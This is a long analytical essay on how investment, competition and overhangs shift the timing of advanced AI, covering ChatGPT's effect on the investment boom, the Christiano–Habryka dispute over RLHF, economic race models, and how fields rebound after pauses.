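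So a better way to estimate ChatGPT's effect is to ask how much later the boom would have started without it. Suppose the boom raises the growth of compute from g₀-fold to g₁-fold a year, and that ChatGPT started it m months early. Once the boom has begun in both cases, the time gained is

m × (1 − ln g₀ / ln g₁)

The gain is always less than m, because compute would have been growing anyway in the months before the later boom. With growth of fivefold a year during the boom, the formula gives:

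| How much earlier the boom started | Growth without the boom: fourfold a year | Threefold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 days | 29 days | 52 days |
| 6 months | 25 days | 58 days | 104 days |
| 12 months | 51 days | 116 days | 208 days |

In this table, a six-month delay gives a result in Christiano's range if compute would have grown fourfold a year without the boom, and in Habryka's range if it would have grown threefold. The two could therefore have agreed about everything ChatGPT did and still reached different estimates, because they made different assumptions about what would have happened without it.

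Without ChatGPT, the boom seems unlikely to have started much later, because OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, less than four months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT started the boom three months early, it brought advanced AI forward by 13–52 days. This estimate overlaps with the upper part of Christiano's range and falls just below Habryka's.

### How companies pay for it

The loop is strongest when revenue from AI products funds the next round of investment, but so far it funds only part of it. OpenAI's forecasts imply that revenue of about $35 billion will cover 44% of its spending in 2026, rising to about 72% in 2027, and that investors will have to provide the rest.

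The largest technology companies have paid for their data centres out of profits from other businesses, but this is changing. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were short by $45.2 billion a year later.

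A successful AI product can weaken the loop. Alphabet's managers admitted that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. If people use AI answers instead of those links, Alphabet could lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

Lenders have made up part of the shortfall. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they would have available.

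Supply can limit investment too. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

### DeepSeek's R1

An advance in AI can also make investors expect less spending. If a laboratory finds a way to do the same work with a tenth of the chips, it needs fewer chips unless it does at least ten times as much work.

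Investors had this worry in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at that time the largest one-day loss for any company.

The companies that buy the chips increased their spending. In early February 2025, Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year, well above their 2024 totals. By the third quarter, the four largest buyers were spending $113 billion a quarter, up from an average of just over $60 billion in 2024.

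This shows that a sharp fall in share prices need not reduce investment. R1 didn't necessarily increase spending, though, because Microsoft and Meta had announced large increases before Nvidia's shares fell. Share prices also fell in October 2026, for the opposite reason. Investors thought the four companies were spending too much and took nearly $900 billion off their market value, but the companies left their spending plans for the year almost unchanged.

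If the buyers had cut back, the resulting delay could have been larger than R1's direct contribution. A permanent 10% cut in the field's compute would delay milestones by about 24 days when compute is growing fivefold a year. A 10% improvement in training efficiency gains only about 11 days at first, and that lead then fades.

### Whether the loop outweighs the direct effect

ChatGPT's success probably drew in more investment. OpenAI had already developed the underlying technology, so the release added little to research, and most of the one to four weeks in Christiano's estimate must come from how other people responded. The same is true of Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks. On either estimate, the effect of these reactions is positive and larger than the direct effect. ChatGPT therefore supports the claim that investment brings AI forward, but is evidence against the claim that the direct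 effect makes up most of the total.

The loop is weaker for an ordinary investment in compute. Suppose that the investment puts the field permanently one day ahead. If revenue triples each year and depends only on how good the models are, it is then about 0.3% higher than it would have been. If spending on compute rises in proportion, the field has 0.3% more compute, which gains about another 0.7 days. This further lead also raises revenue, and so on. The table adds up all the rounds, using OpenAI's figures for the first two rows:

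| Share of compute spending that rises with revenue | Extra days for each day of direct gain | Extra days if higher prices absorb half of the new spending |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 72% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The loop clearly outweighs the direct effect only if nearly all spending follows revenue and chip prices hardly rise. Outside investors could strengthen the loop if they respond to better models more than customers do. But revenue also depends on how quickly businesses learn to use AI, and one extra day of AI progress won't speed up that learning by a full day.

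There may not be time for many rounds either. If each round needs a new data centre, only one or perhaps two can happen before a milestone two years away. The first round adds at most 0.7 days for each day of direct gain, so the timing of a near milestone depends mainly on the direct effect and on whatever money investors can move quickly.

When we consider investment by the whole industry, most of the loop between successful products and further investment counts as a direct effect rather than a reaction, because the chips that companies buy with their revenue are already part of that investment.

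## How competition changes the pace

A laboratory's rivals can reduce or increase the effect of its work on the pace of AI progress. If they would soon have done the same work, the laboratory brings that progress forward only by the time they would have taken to do it. But if its success alarms them, they may spend more and release products sooner than they had planned.

### Work that someone else would soon have done

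The more of the work others would soon have done anyway (its replaceability), the smaller the direct time gained, D, because the baseline already includes their plans.

In the earlier example, a training method comes out in March, six months before another team would have published it. Suppose AI research depends on ten roughly equal inputs, this method is one of them, and the field works at 90% of full speed without it. Between March and September, the field then does six months of work instead of 5.4, a gain of about 18 days. After September, the field would have the method either way, so the lead stops growing.

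The result is less predictable if the field needs all ten inputs to reach the milestone. Getting the method early doesn't bring the milestone forward if the field is still waiting for another input. If the method is the last input to arrive, and the field has had the other nine since March, the milestone arrives six months early. If each of the ten is equally likely to be last, the average gain is at most 18 days.

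If the other team abandons its own version in March, it saves six months of work. If that team does 1% of the field's work, the saving adds about two days to the gain.

The most uncertain number is usually how long others would have taken. Suppose there is an 80% chance that another team would have published after six months, and a 20% chance that none would have for three years. The average interval is then 12 months, and the average gain in the first example is 37 days. More than half of that gain comes from the 20% chance that the work was hard to replace.

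### Whether others would have adopted RLHF

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about replaceability as well as about ChatGPT's effect on investment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without his own earlier work. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, according to Christiano, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano thought that if the field had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

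Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF training by the time ChatGPT came out. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, which seemed long enough for others to have tried. The gap was almost two and a half years, though OpenAI had used RLHF on other models in between. He also didn't count Schulman as independent evidence, because he thought Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Habryka wanted to see teams elsewhere that had adopted RLHF without Christiano's influence.

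DeepMind comes closest. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback. But Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had started OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models before he moved to DeepMind.

The two men also disagreed about how good the substitutes for RLHF were. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, to imitate good answers, and had trained the next, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. One commenter, who had tried to get good dialogue out of text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions, so neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF. Another commenter doubted that average scores on ordinary tasks were enough to judge the substitutes, because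 a company also needs to prevent its chatbot from misbehaving when thousands of people are trying to make it do so.

Habryka also complained that safety researchers, as he remembered it, had justified their work on RLHF partly by saying that it probably wouldn't happen without them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that others would have done it anyway. A commenter replied that doing something sooner or differently can matter even if others would have done it later. This is true, but it applies to the work's harms as well as its benefits.

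How long a replacement for ChatGPT would have taken depends on how much of the history we remove. If we remove only ChatGPT, a replacement was probably months away, because Anthropic and DeepMind had both trained models with human feedback. If we remove all of the safety researchers' work on RLHF since 2017, those two projects might not have existed either, and a replacement could have taken years.

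### What economists' race models predict

Economists have studied how firms respond to an extra rival. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered firms competing for a prize that goes only to the first to make some innovation. If hᵢ is firm i's rate of success, which rises with its spending, and H is the sum of all the firms' rates, the chance that firm i has won by time t is

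(hᵢ / H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

A firm's chance of having succeeded first by a given time is its share of the total effort multiplied by the chance that any firm has succeeded by then. With three equal firms and a combined success rate, H, of 0.97 a year, there is a 62% chance that someone succeeds within a year, and each firm has a 21% chance of being first.

In Loury's model, each firm commits its research money at the start. Once there are at least two firms, a further rival lowers each one's chance of winning, so each commits less. Lee and Wilde (1980) showed that this conclusion depends on how firms pay for research. In their version, firms pay every year until one of them wins. A new rival makes a slow firm more likely to lose the prize, and a firm that speeds up doesn't have to pay for as long. Each firm therefore spends more when a rival joins.

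The table shows an example of both versions. The prize is worth $100 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and a firm's yearly rate of success is 0.1 times the square root of its spending in billions of dollars.

| | Firms pay at the start (Loury) | Firms pay every year (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per firm, two firms | $12.3 billion | $12.9 billion a year |
| Spending per firm, three firms | $10.5 billion | $16.7 billion a year |
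| Average wait with two firms | 17.1 months | 16.7 months |
| Average wait if a third joins and the others don't react | 11.7 months | 10.6 months |
| Average wait once they react | 12.3 months | 9.8 months |

The third firm's own work brings the innovation forward by about five and a half months in Loury's version and six in Lee and Wilde's. The existing firms' reactions delay it by about three weeks in Loury's version and bring it forward by nearly four more weeks in Lee and Wilde's. D is much larger than R in both versions because the existing firms change their spending by less than the newcomer adds, and because extra spending by any one firm has diminishing returns. In Lee and Wilde's version, a monopolist more than doubles its spending when it meets its first rival, but this reaction brings the innovation forward by only about four months, compared with 31 months from the rival's own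 work.

Each version partly fits AI. A laboratory commits money to a data centre long before the centre is usable, as in Loury's model, but it can adjust its spending on rented compute and salaries as the race goes on. Other assumptions fit badly, because AI laboratories can earn a great deal in second place and they learn from one another. Both models also rest on the assumption that a firm's past research doesn't improve its chances, so no firm is ever ahead. The most important assumption is that the newcomer brings its own resources. If it instead hires researchers away from its rivals and outbids those rivals for chips, D is much smaller than in the table.

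In 2005, Philippe Aghion and his co-authors reported an inverted-U relation between competition and innovation among British companies, with innovation highest at a moderate level of competition. They measured competition by how low profit margins were, and innovation by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. In their explanation, firms know who is ahead. Firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition, but a firm that is behind has little reason to catch up if competition will then destroy its profits. As competition increases, more industries end up with a clear leader and a follower that has little reason to innovate.

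On this theory, competition should speed up AI as long as the leading laboratories are closely matched. If one of them pulled well ahead and prices were low, its rivals might give up. AI laboratories may be harder to discourage than the firms in the model, because their investors have funded large losses in the hope of much larger returns later.

### More followers and more capable leaders

The number of laboratories that can compete depends on the cost of training a good model, which falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

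"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford to train a model with a given level of performance (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). The largest investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they reach new capabilities first and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

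Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If algorithms also become 3.5 times as efficient each year, as in the model of time horizons, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls to about a fifth each year. Matching a $1 billion training run would then cost about $200 million after one year and $40 million after two.

If budgets stay constant and everyone uses the same methods, a follower's delay depends only on its budget relative to the leader's. A follower with half the leader's budget arrives five months later, one with a tenth arrives 17 months later, and one with a hundredth arrives almost three years later. Faster improvements in efficiency shorten these delays, but the leader still has the same multiple of the follower's effective compute.

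In practice the delays can be longer, because the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. They can also be shorter if a follower gets a capability through a leader's product, or if a leader releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Leaders also lose their advantage where better performance stops being useful. For example, classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could add very little after that.

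The access effect doesn't bring the next milestone forward by itself, because a leader will normally reach it before any of the new followers. A follower can still change the date if it makes discoveries that the leaders use, or if it worries them into moving faster.

### Whether one more leading laboratory matters

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that a careful laboratory near the front of the field could do a lot for safety while having "a relatively small marginal impact" on the pace of AI. It would limit that impact by not releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was president and co-founder of Anthropic and owned a large stake in it.

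One commenter thought he had badly underestimated the pressure that a new competitor creates. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months in the previous nine months alone, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have. The commenter thought that hardly anyone else was close to OpenAI and that Google had not been a serious competitor for months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and later with a basic version of GPT-4. The commenter expected Anthropic's new model, which could read 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) at once, to push OpenAI to produce something impressive in reply.

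Karnofsky answered that releasing a product months early is very different from bringing advanced AI forward by as many months. The commenter replied that those months were a lower bound on the speedup, since an earlier release also brings in investment, talent and demand for chips earlier.

Karnofsky didn't accept this. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the most important laboratories already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. How much the delay would have slowed later progress depends on what investors respond to. If they need a certain amount of time after the first burst of excitement, an earlier release brings all their later investment forward. If they respond to how capable the best visible model is, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4's stays the same. Karnofsky expected the truth to be somewhere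 in between. He also couldn't see how moving a series of events forward by three months could bring the final result forward by more than three months.

The earlier calculation for ChatGPT supports him on this last point. If the investment boom started three to five months early, advanced AI would arrive between about 13 and 87 days early, depending on how fast compute would have grown without the boom. The commenter's figure is therefore too high unless competition also sped up research. Even the smaller effect assumes that Anthropic caused the earlier releases, and the commenter gave no direct evidence that it did.

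A new laboratory may slow the field down if its staff come from a competitor, as Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Suppose a laboratory splits into two equal halves that share nothing, and that compute grows fivefold a year. Each half then reaches every milestone about 157 days later than the undivided laboratory would have, because it has to wait for its compute to double. In practice, discoveries leak and the new laboratory raises its own money, so the delay is shorter and the split may even speed up progress. But the new laboratory's direct effect on the pace can still be close to zero or negative at first, and most of its influence on when advanced AI arrives comes from the extra money it attracts and its rivals' reactions.

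In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, considered what would happen if the company dropped out of the race. He expected the other companies to be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious researchers. He thought AI progress would slow, but mostly because some people had stopped working on capabilities.

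This is a claim that D makes up most of the effect. The rival companies Karnofsky describes also behave more like the firms in Loury's model, which spend less when they face more competition, while those the commenter describes behave like the firms in Lee and Wilde's model, which spend more. Karnofsky's answer assumes that Anthropic's researchers would leave capabilities work altogether. If they joined OpenAI or Google instead, the field would lose much less.

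### The AI safety community's part in founding laboratories

The largest estimates of acceleration are for the AI safety community as a whole. In messages reprinted in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka wrote that the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He also suspected that warnings about powerful AI had made more people want to build it.

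People who discussed the post gave very different figures. The table sets them beside the estimates for smaller parts of the community's work:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| A commenter on Karnofsky's playbook | Anthropic's existence, over nine months | 3–5 months |
| A commenter on the Lightcone post | The community's influence on the leading laboratories | Less than 4 years |
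| Another commenter on the Lightcone post | The community's whole influence | About 5 years |

Another participant had thought people believed the speed-up was 10 to 40 years. Someone else put the chance of a speed-up of more than 10 years at only 3%, which would still add nearly four months to the average.

The commenter who put the gain at less than four years gave the most detailed argument. Even if the community had caused the serious pursuit of AGI to begin ten years early, the commenter reasoned, the end date would have moved much less than the start date. Video games would have kept creating demand for powerful graphics chips, and other industries would have paid for better chip factories. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try training large models, until one of them persuaded investors to pay for more. A field that started late would have had far better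 hardware and could have made the easy discoveries much faster. It would have needed the full ten years only if most progress had come from ideas that had to be found in order, and the commenter thought that trial and error and better hardware had mattered more.

A delay of several decades is hard to believe, because I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965, and one commenter listed several prominent AI researchers, including DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, who would have worked on AI without the community. A delay of a few years is easier to defend, because the early laboratories led to later ones. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly to counter Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, and OpenAI's staff later founded Anthropic. If DeepMind had started five years later, OpenAI and Anthropic might have started later too.

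We can infer little from these estimates about what the community adds today. Karnofsky told Wiblin that if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take up the investment and much of the talent. The community's early work could still have brought advanced AI forward by several years, since each founder or funder was much harder to replace when few people took AGI seriously.

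Members of the community still start AI companies. In 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize to work towards automating the whole economy. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people from an organisation they associated with safety were now hastening AI. But Mechanize was entering a field in which the largest companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

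### Competition since 2025

DeepSeek's R1 showed how quickly a follower can catch up. DeepSeek released the model's weights in January 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI released the full version of its comparable model, o1, and four months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different measures, so the gap may have narrowed by less than they suggest.

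A leader that is three months ahead may bring its work forward by more than three months, because followers can read what it publishes, train on its models' answers and, at the very least, know that its approach works. In the calculation above, a follower using the same methods would need about two-thirds of the leader's budget to stay only three months behind. A follower that stays that close with much less has probably learned from the leader, and would have taken longer alone.

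The leading companies were also close together. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. At the start of December, Altman had declared a "code red" and told OpenAI's staff to put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Aghion and his co-authors would expect this kind of reaction from firms that are nearly level.

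It is less clear how much such a reaction speeds up research. Moving staff from advertising to ChatGPT may improve the product without producing better algorithms, and could take people away from longer-term work. A company that already releases a new model every month or two also can't bring a release forward by much. The reaction would matter more if it led the company to raise its research budget for years.

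Laboratory leaders disagree about whether rivals keep them from slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be better but would require coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also like more time, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

Karnofsky had rejected this view in his interview with Wiblin. He thought that too many people in AI either didn't believe in the risks or didn't care about them, and would race whatever everyone else did. If he is right, other laboratories react little when one speeds up or slows down, so its effect on when advanced AI arrives is mostly direct. If Hassabis and Amodei are right, each laboratory's speed depends partly on the others', so extra investment by one also speeds up its rivals. Leaders have a reason to blame competitors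 for a pace that also makes them money, so their statements are weak evidence on their own. The training pauses of 2026 show that a laboratory will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals.

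## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

Investment can also use up opportunities that would otherwise have helped the field later. If a laboratory makes an easy discovery this year, nobody can gain time by making it next year. Progress then slows, and the field loses some of the time it gained. This effect lowers R, whereas the reactions of customers, investors and rivals mostly raise it.

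The argument depends on overhangs, which are unused resources that developers could later turn quickly into progress. A hardware overhang consists of chips that people use for other things but that could train or run much more powerful AI. An algorithmic overhang consists of improvements that researchers could easily find but few have looked for. A spending overhang is the extra money that companies would raise for AI if they knew what it could do.

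Suppose no company would ever pay more than $100 billion to train a model. Spending could rise a hundredfold if the largest training run now costs $1 billion, but only tenfold if it costs $10 billion. The real spending overhang, meaning the room left for spending to grow, has probably shrunk a great deal already, since another tenfold rise in the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would take it to over $7 trillion a year. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly planned for its compute to grow more slowly after about 2028, which fits the pattern of fast growth now and slower growth later.

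### Christiano's two versions of the argument

Christiano first used the argument to defend his work on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and investment would have started lower and then risen faster once they saw their mistake. He similarly attributed ChatGPT's impact to people not having noticed how good language models already were, and he expected them to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

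Christiano thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. He believes that most useful safety work will happen when dangerous systems are close, so he values a month then far more than a month in 2018. A delay could therefore lose most of its value for him even if AI still arrived a full month later.

Later in 2023, he applied the argument to language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements would accumulate, and companies would make them quickly once they had a reason to. He guessed that each day gained in 2023 by improving agents would slow later progress by half a day, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

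In the terms used here, D is one day, R is −0.5 and the total is half a day. Even at 0.9, investment in agents brings AI forward, because the direct effect is larger than this reaction.

Christiano didn't think all investment gives back some of the time it gains. He reasoned that moving every kind of progress forward by one day makes AI arrive exactly one day sooner, so the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress. Neglected areas give back time because others would have expanded into them later, so well-funded areas must gain extra time. He expected software to give back time, and more or better chips to gain extra time. The model of compute and algorithms has the same pattern, because the gain from a permanent rise in compute grows as algorithms improve, while a one-off lead in algorithms fades.

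Events since 2023 partly fit his prediction about agents. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, while laboratories have moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning and coding agents. But nobody can observe how much slower progress would have been in these years if companies had invested heavily in agents sooner.

### OpenAI's case for starting sooner

In February 2023, Sam Altman argued that it might be safer to build AGI soon, before a large stock of spare chips (a hardware overhang) accumulates. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues for a gradual transition, which would give people and governments time to adapt. A copy on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, includes the claim that shorter timelines are more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". If few spare chips exist when AGI arrives,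 its developers have to wait for more before they can train a successor with a hundred times the compute.

Altman assumes that AGI can come sooner, since starting early is what avoids the overhang. The slower takeoff affects when later systems arrive. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2034, and the step from AGI to a far more powerful system takes five years instead of one. AGI then comes four years earlier, but the more powerful system still arrives in 2035.

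The successor would probably arrive no later than in the baseline. By 2034, the field that started early would have had four years of help from AGI. It would also have at least as many chips as the other field, unless its early start had somehow reduced chip production.

Critics also doubt that starting early would make the takeoff slow. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the chips used to train a model become free when training ends. Its developers can then use them to run many copies of the model, so an overhang can appear even if no chips were idle before. The page adds that Altman later sought far more computing hardware. This is hard to reconcile with his argument, because any later algorithmic discovery could then be used on more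 chips.

### What catching up does to the dates

A small example shows how a field can lose its lead without falling behind. Suppose ordinary research adds 10 points of progress a year. An overhang of easy improvements is worth another 12 points, but nobody works on it until year five, when customers suddenly want agents and the field collects all 12 points within the year. Now suppose that an early investor pays for half of those improvements in year one. The lead in the last column is how long the field without the push would need to reach the same level:

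| End of year | Points without the push | Points with the push | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 7 months |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | 7 months |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 3 months |
| 5 | 62 | 62 | None |
| 6 | 72 | 72 | None |

A milestone at 25 points arrives seven months early, but one at 72 points arrives on the same date as it would without the push. D is seven months for both, but R is minus seven months for the later milestone, so its total is zero. Progress is also less abrupt with the push, because the field gains 16 points in year five instead of 22.

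The lead disappears here because the rush into agents happens in year five regardless of the field's progress. If the rush instead began when the field reached 40 points, the push would bring the rush forward too, and some of the lead would remain. Some would also remain if some of the easy improvements took longer to find. If the field without the push had found only nine of the 12 by the end of year five, it would still be three points behind, or nearly four months at the ordinary pace.

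The push would delay AI only if the field that received it ended year five with fewer than 62 points. Making the easy improvements early doesn't reduce the total number of improvements, so a delay would need another cause, such as a loss of funding. Without one, the overhang argument can show at most that the push gains no time. The argument is more relevant to how abrupt later progress will be.

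### How complete the catch-up would be

People have discussed how fast a field catches up mostly in arguments about pausing AI. A pause is the opposite of investment, so if a field quickly makes up for a pause, early investment should also have little lasting effect.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* describes the rebound that opponents of a pause fear. Instead of gaining one point of progress a year for ten years, the field gains nothing for nine years and then all ten points in the tenth. This requires everything needed for ten points of progress to be ready when the pause ends.

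Better AI needs chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including tools for managing huge training runs and teams of skilled people in one place. According to one post, a pause in AI development would reduce demand for all of these. Chipmakers would do less research and build fewer factories, investors would fund less AI research, and fewer people would enter the field.

Much of the work also has to happen in sequence. A laboratory may, for example, have to train one model before it can see what to change in the next. The author therefore expected that large parts of an overhang would take almost as long to work through after a pause as they would have taken without one. The author also took the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause wouldn't create an overhang big enough to remove nearly every bottleneck.

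Even an instant rebound wouldn't recover all the time lost to a long pause. If AI would have arrived in three years and a pause lasts five, AI will arrive at least two years late, however fast progress is afterwards.

AI's demand for chips and power makes a full rebound less likely. The stock of AI chips has grown quickly because AI companies pay for it. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, and the biggest projects need new power plants and chip factories that take years to build. Few investors would fund these plants and factories during a pause that might last indefinitely.

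The same evidence weakens the idea that investment uses up a hardware overhang. Christiano noted that if laboratories bought every available chip, they could train larger models the next year but would then have to wait for TSMC to make more. That is true over a year or two, but over a longer period the purchases encourage TSMC to build more factories, and the field ends up with more chips than it otherwise would have.

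Other technologies offer little evidence of strong rebounds. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and the technology then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Drivers then used jet engines developed for aircraft, and the record rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite return to its old trend.

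Progress in optical cables stopped and then caught up, but a technical problem within the field caused the stop. People don't usually seem to expect full rebounds. Advocates of nuclear power, for example, hope that lighter regulation would bring building costs back to 1960s levels, but they don't claim that it would immediately lower costs to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

This is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of those technologies went through a pause that outsiders imposed and later lifted. Still, the one partial rebound supports the post's account. Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving while the record stood still. AI Impacts pointed out that AI, by contrast, was already a major market for graphics chips in 2023 and the only market for Google's own AI chips.

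AI Impacts gives two further reasons to expect a slow recovery. Governments find it easier to extend a ban than to repeal it, and when they do lift one, they often keep stricter rules in place. Investors might return quickly after a ban, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer.

### Pauses that restrain only one input

The post acknowledges that a sharp jump would be much less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the others kept growing. A pause on training new models could do this, because companies would still need chips to serve customers. This possibility has become more important since 2023, because AI companies now earn far more from customers, and some of their customers' demand would survive a ban on training better models.

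Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause of this kind in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Research speed therefore doubles each year even if the laboratory keeps using the same AI model, and more capable AI models increase it further.

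A laboratory that starts a year late has four times the compute it would have had, and can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it again uses half, it moves faster and partly catches up. In Gan's model, a pause of P months at the start means that the final milestone arrives in month

T = 12 × log₂(2^(P/12) + 2^1.5 − 1)

Here 2^1.5 − 1 is proportional to the research effort that the whole period requires. The table gives the results:

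| Length of the pause | Time from the end of the pause to the final milestone | How late the final milestone arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

After a one-year pause, the laboratory recovers more than half of the lost time by the final milestone. The five-year pause has the most abrupt rebound, with 18 months of progress in a single month, but it still delays AI by years, far longer than any other pause. If the one-year pause begins later, 12 months into the period, the laboratory has less time to catch up and reaches the final milestone about nine months late.

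These figures probably exaggerate the rebound. They assume that compute doubles every six months throughout a five-year pause, which means it would grow about a thousandfold while nobody trained a better model. If compute didn't grow at all, every milestone would be late by the full length of the pause. Gan describes a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and hasn't estimated the model's parameters from data.

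Growing compute also makes a pause easier to break. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers a country that starts six months behind the leader. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's level at the start of a pause, but only 5.7 months if both countries have kept adding compute for two years.

Governments might instead limit compute and leave algorithms unrestricted. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, which would compound to a factor of 9 to 3,600 over two years. A limit on training compute would have to fall just as fast to hold capabilities constant. If efficiency improved enough, people could train dangerous models on small computers that nobody monitors. Much of the expected delay could then disappear before the pause ended.

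But researchers may need growing compute to improve algorithms so quickly. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the largest developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller ones have improved at a rate closer to that of hardware. The paper concludes that limits on compute would make new algorithms harder to discover and to use. If so, estimates from years when compute grew rapidly overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a limit.

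Cunningham and colleagues suggest that during a long shortage of compute, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If those methods also worked on large runs, the field could in principle end up further ahead than it would have been without the shortage. The methods would have to save more time than the field had lost, though, and nobody has shown that such methods exist.

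### Why early investment could make later progress faster

Investment that uses up one overhang can leave more of another. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post from the debate over pausing AI, measures capability as the sum of three quantities on a logarithmic scale: spending, computing power per dollar, and capability per unit of computing power. Each can grow only until it has used up a fixed pool. An explosive takeoff begins when the total reaches a threshold. Its speed at that point is

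speed = sum over the three pools of (amount left × share used per year)

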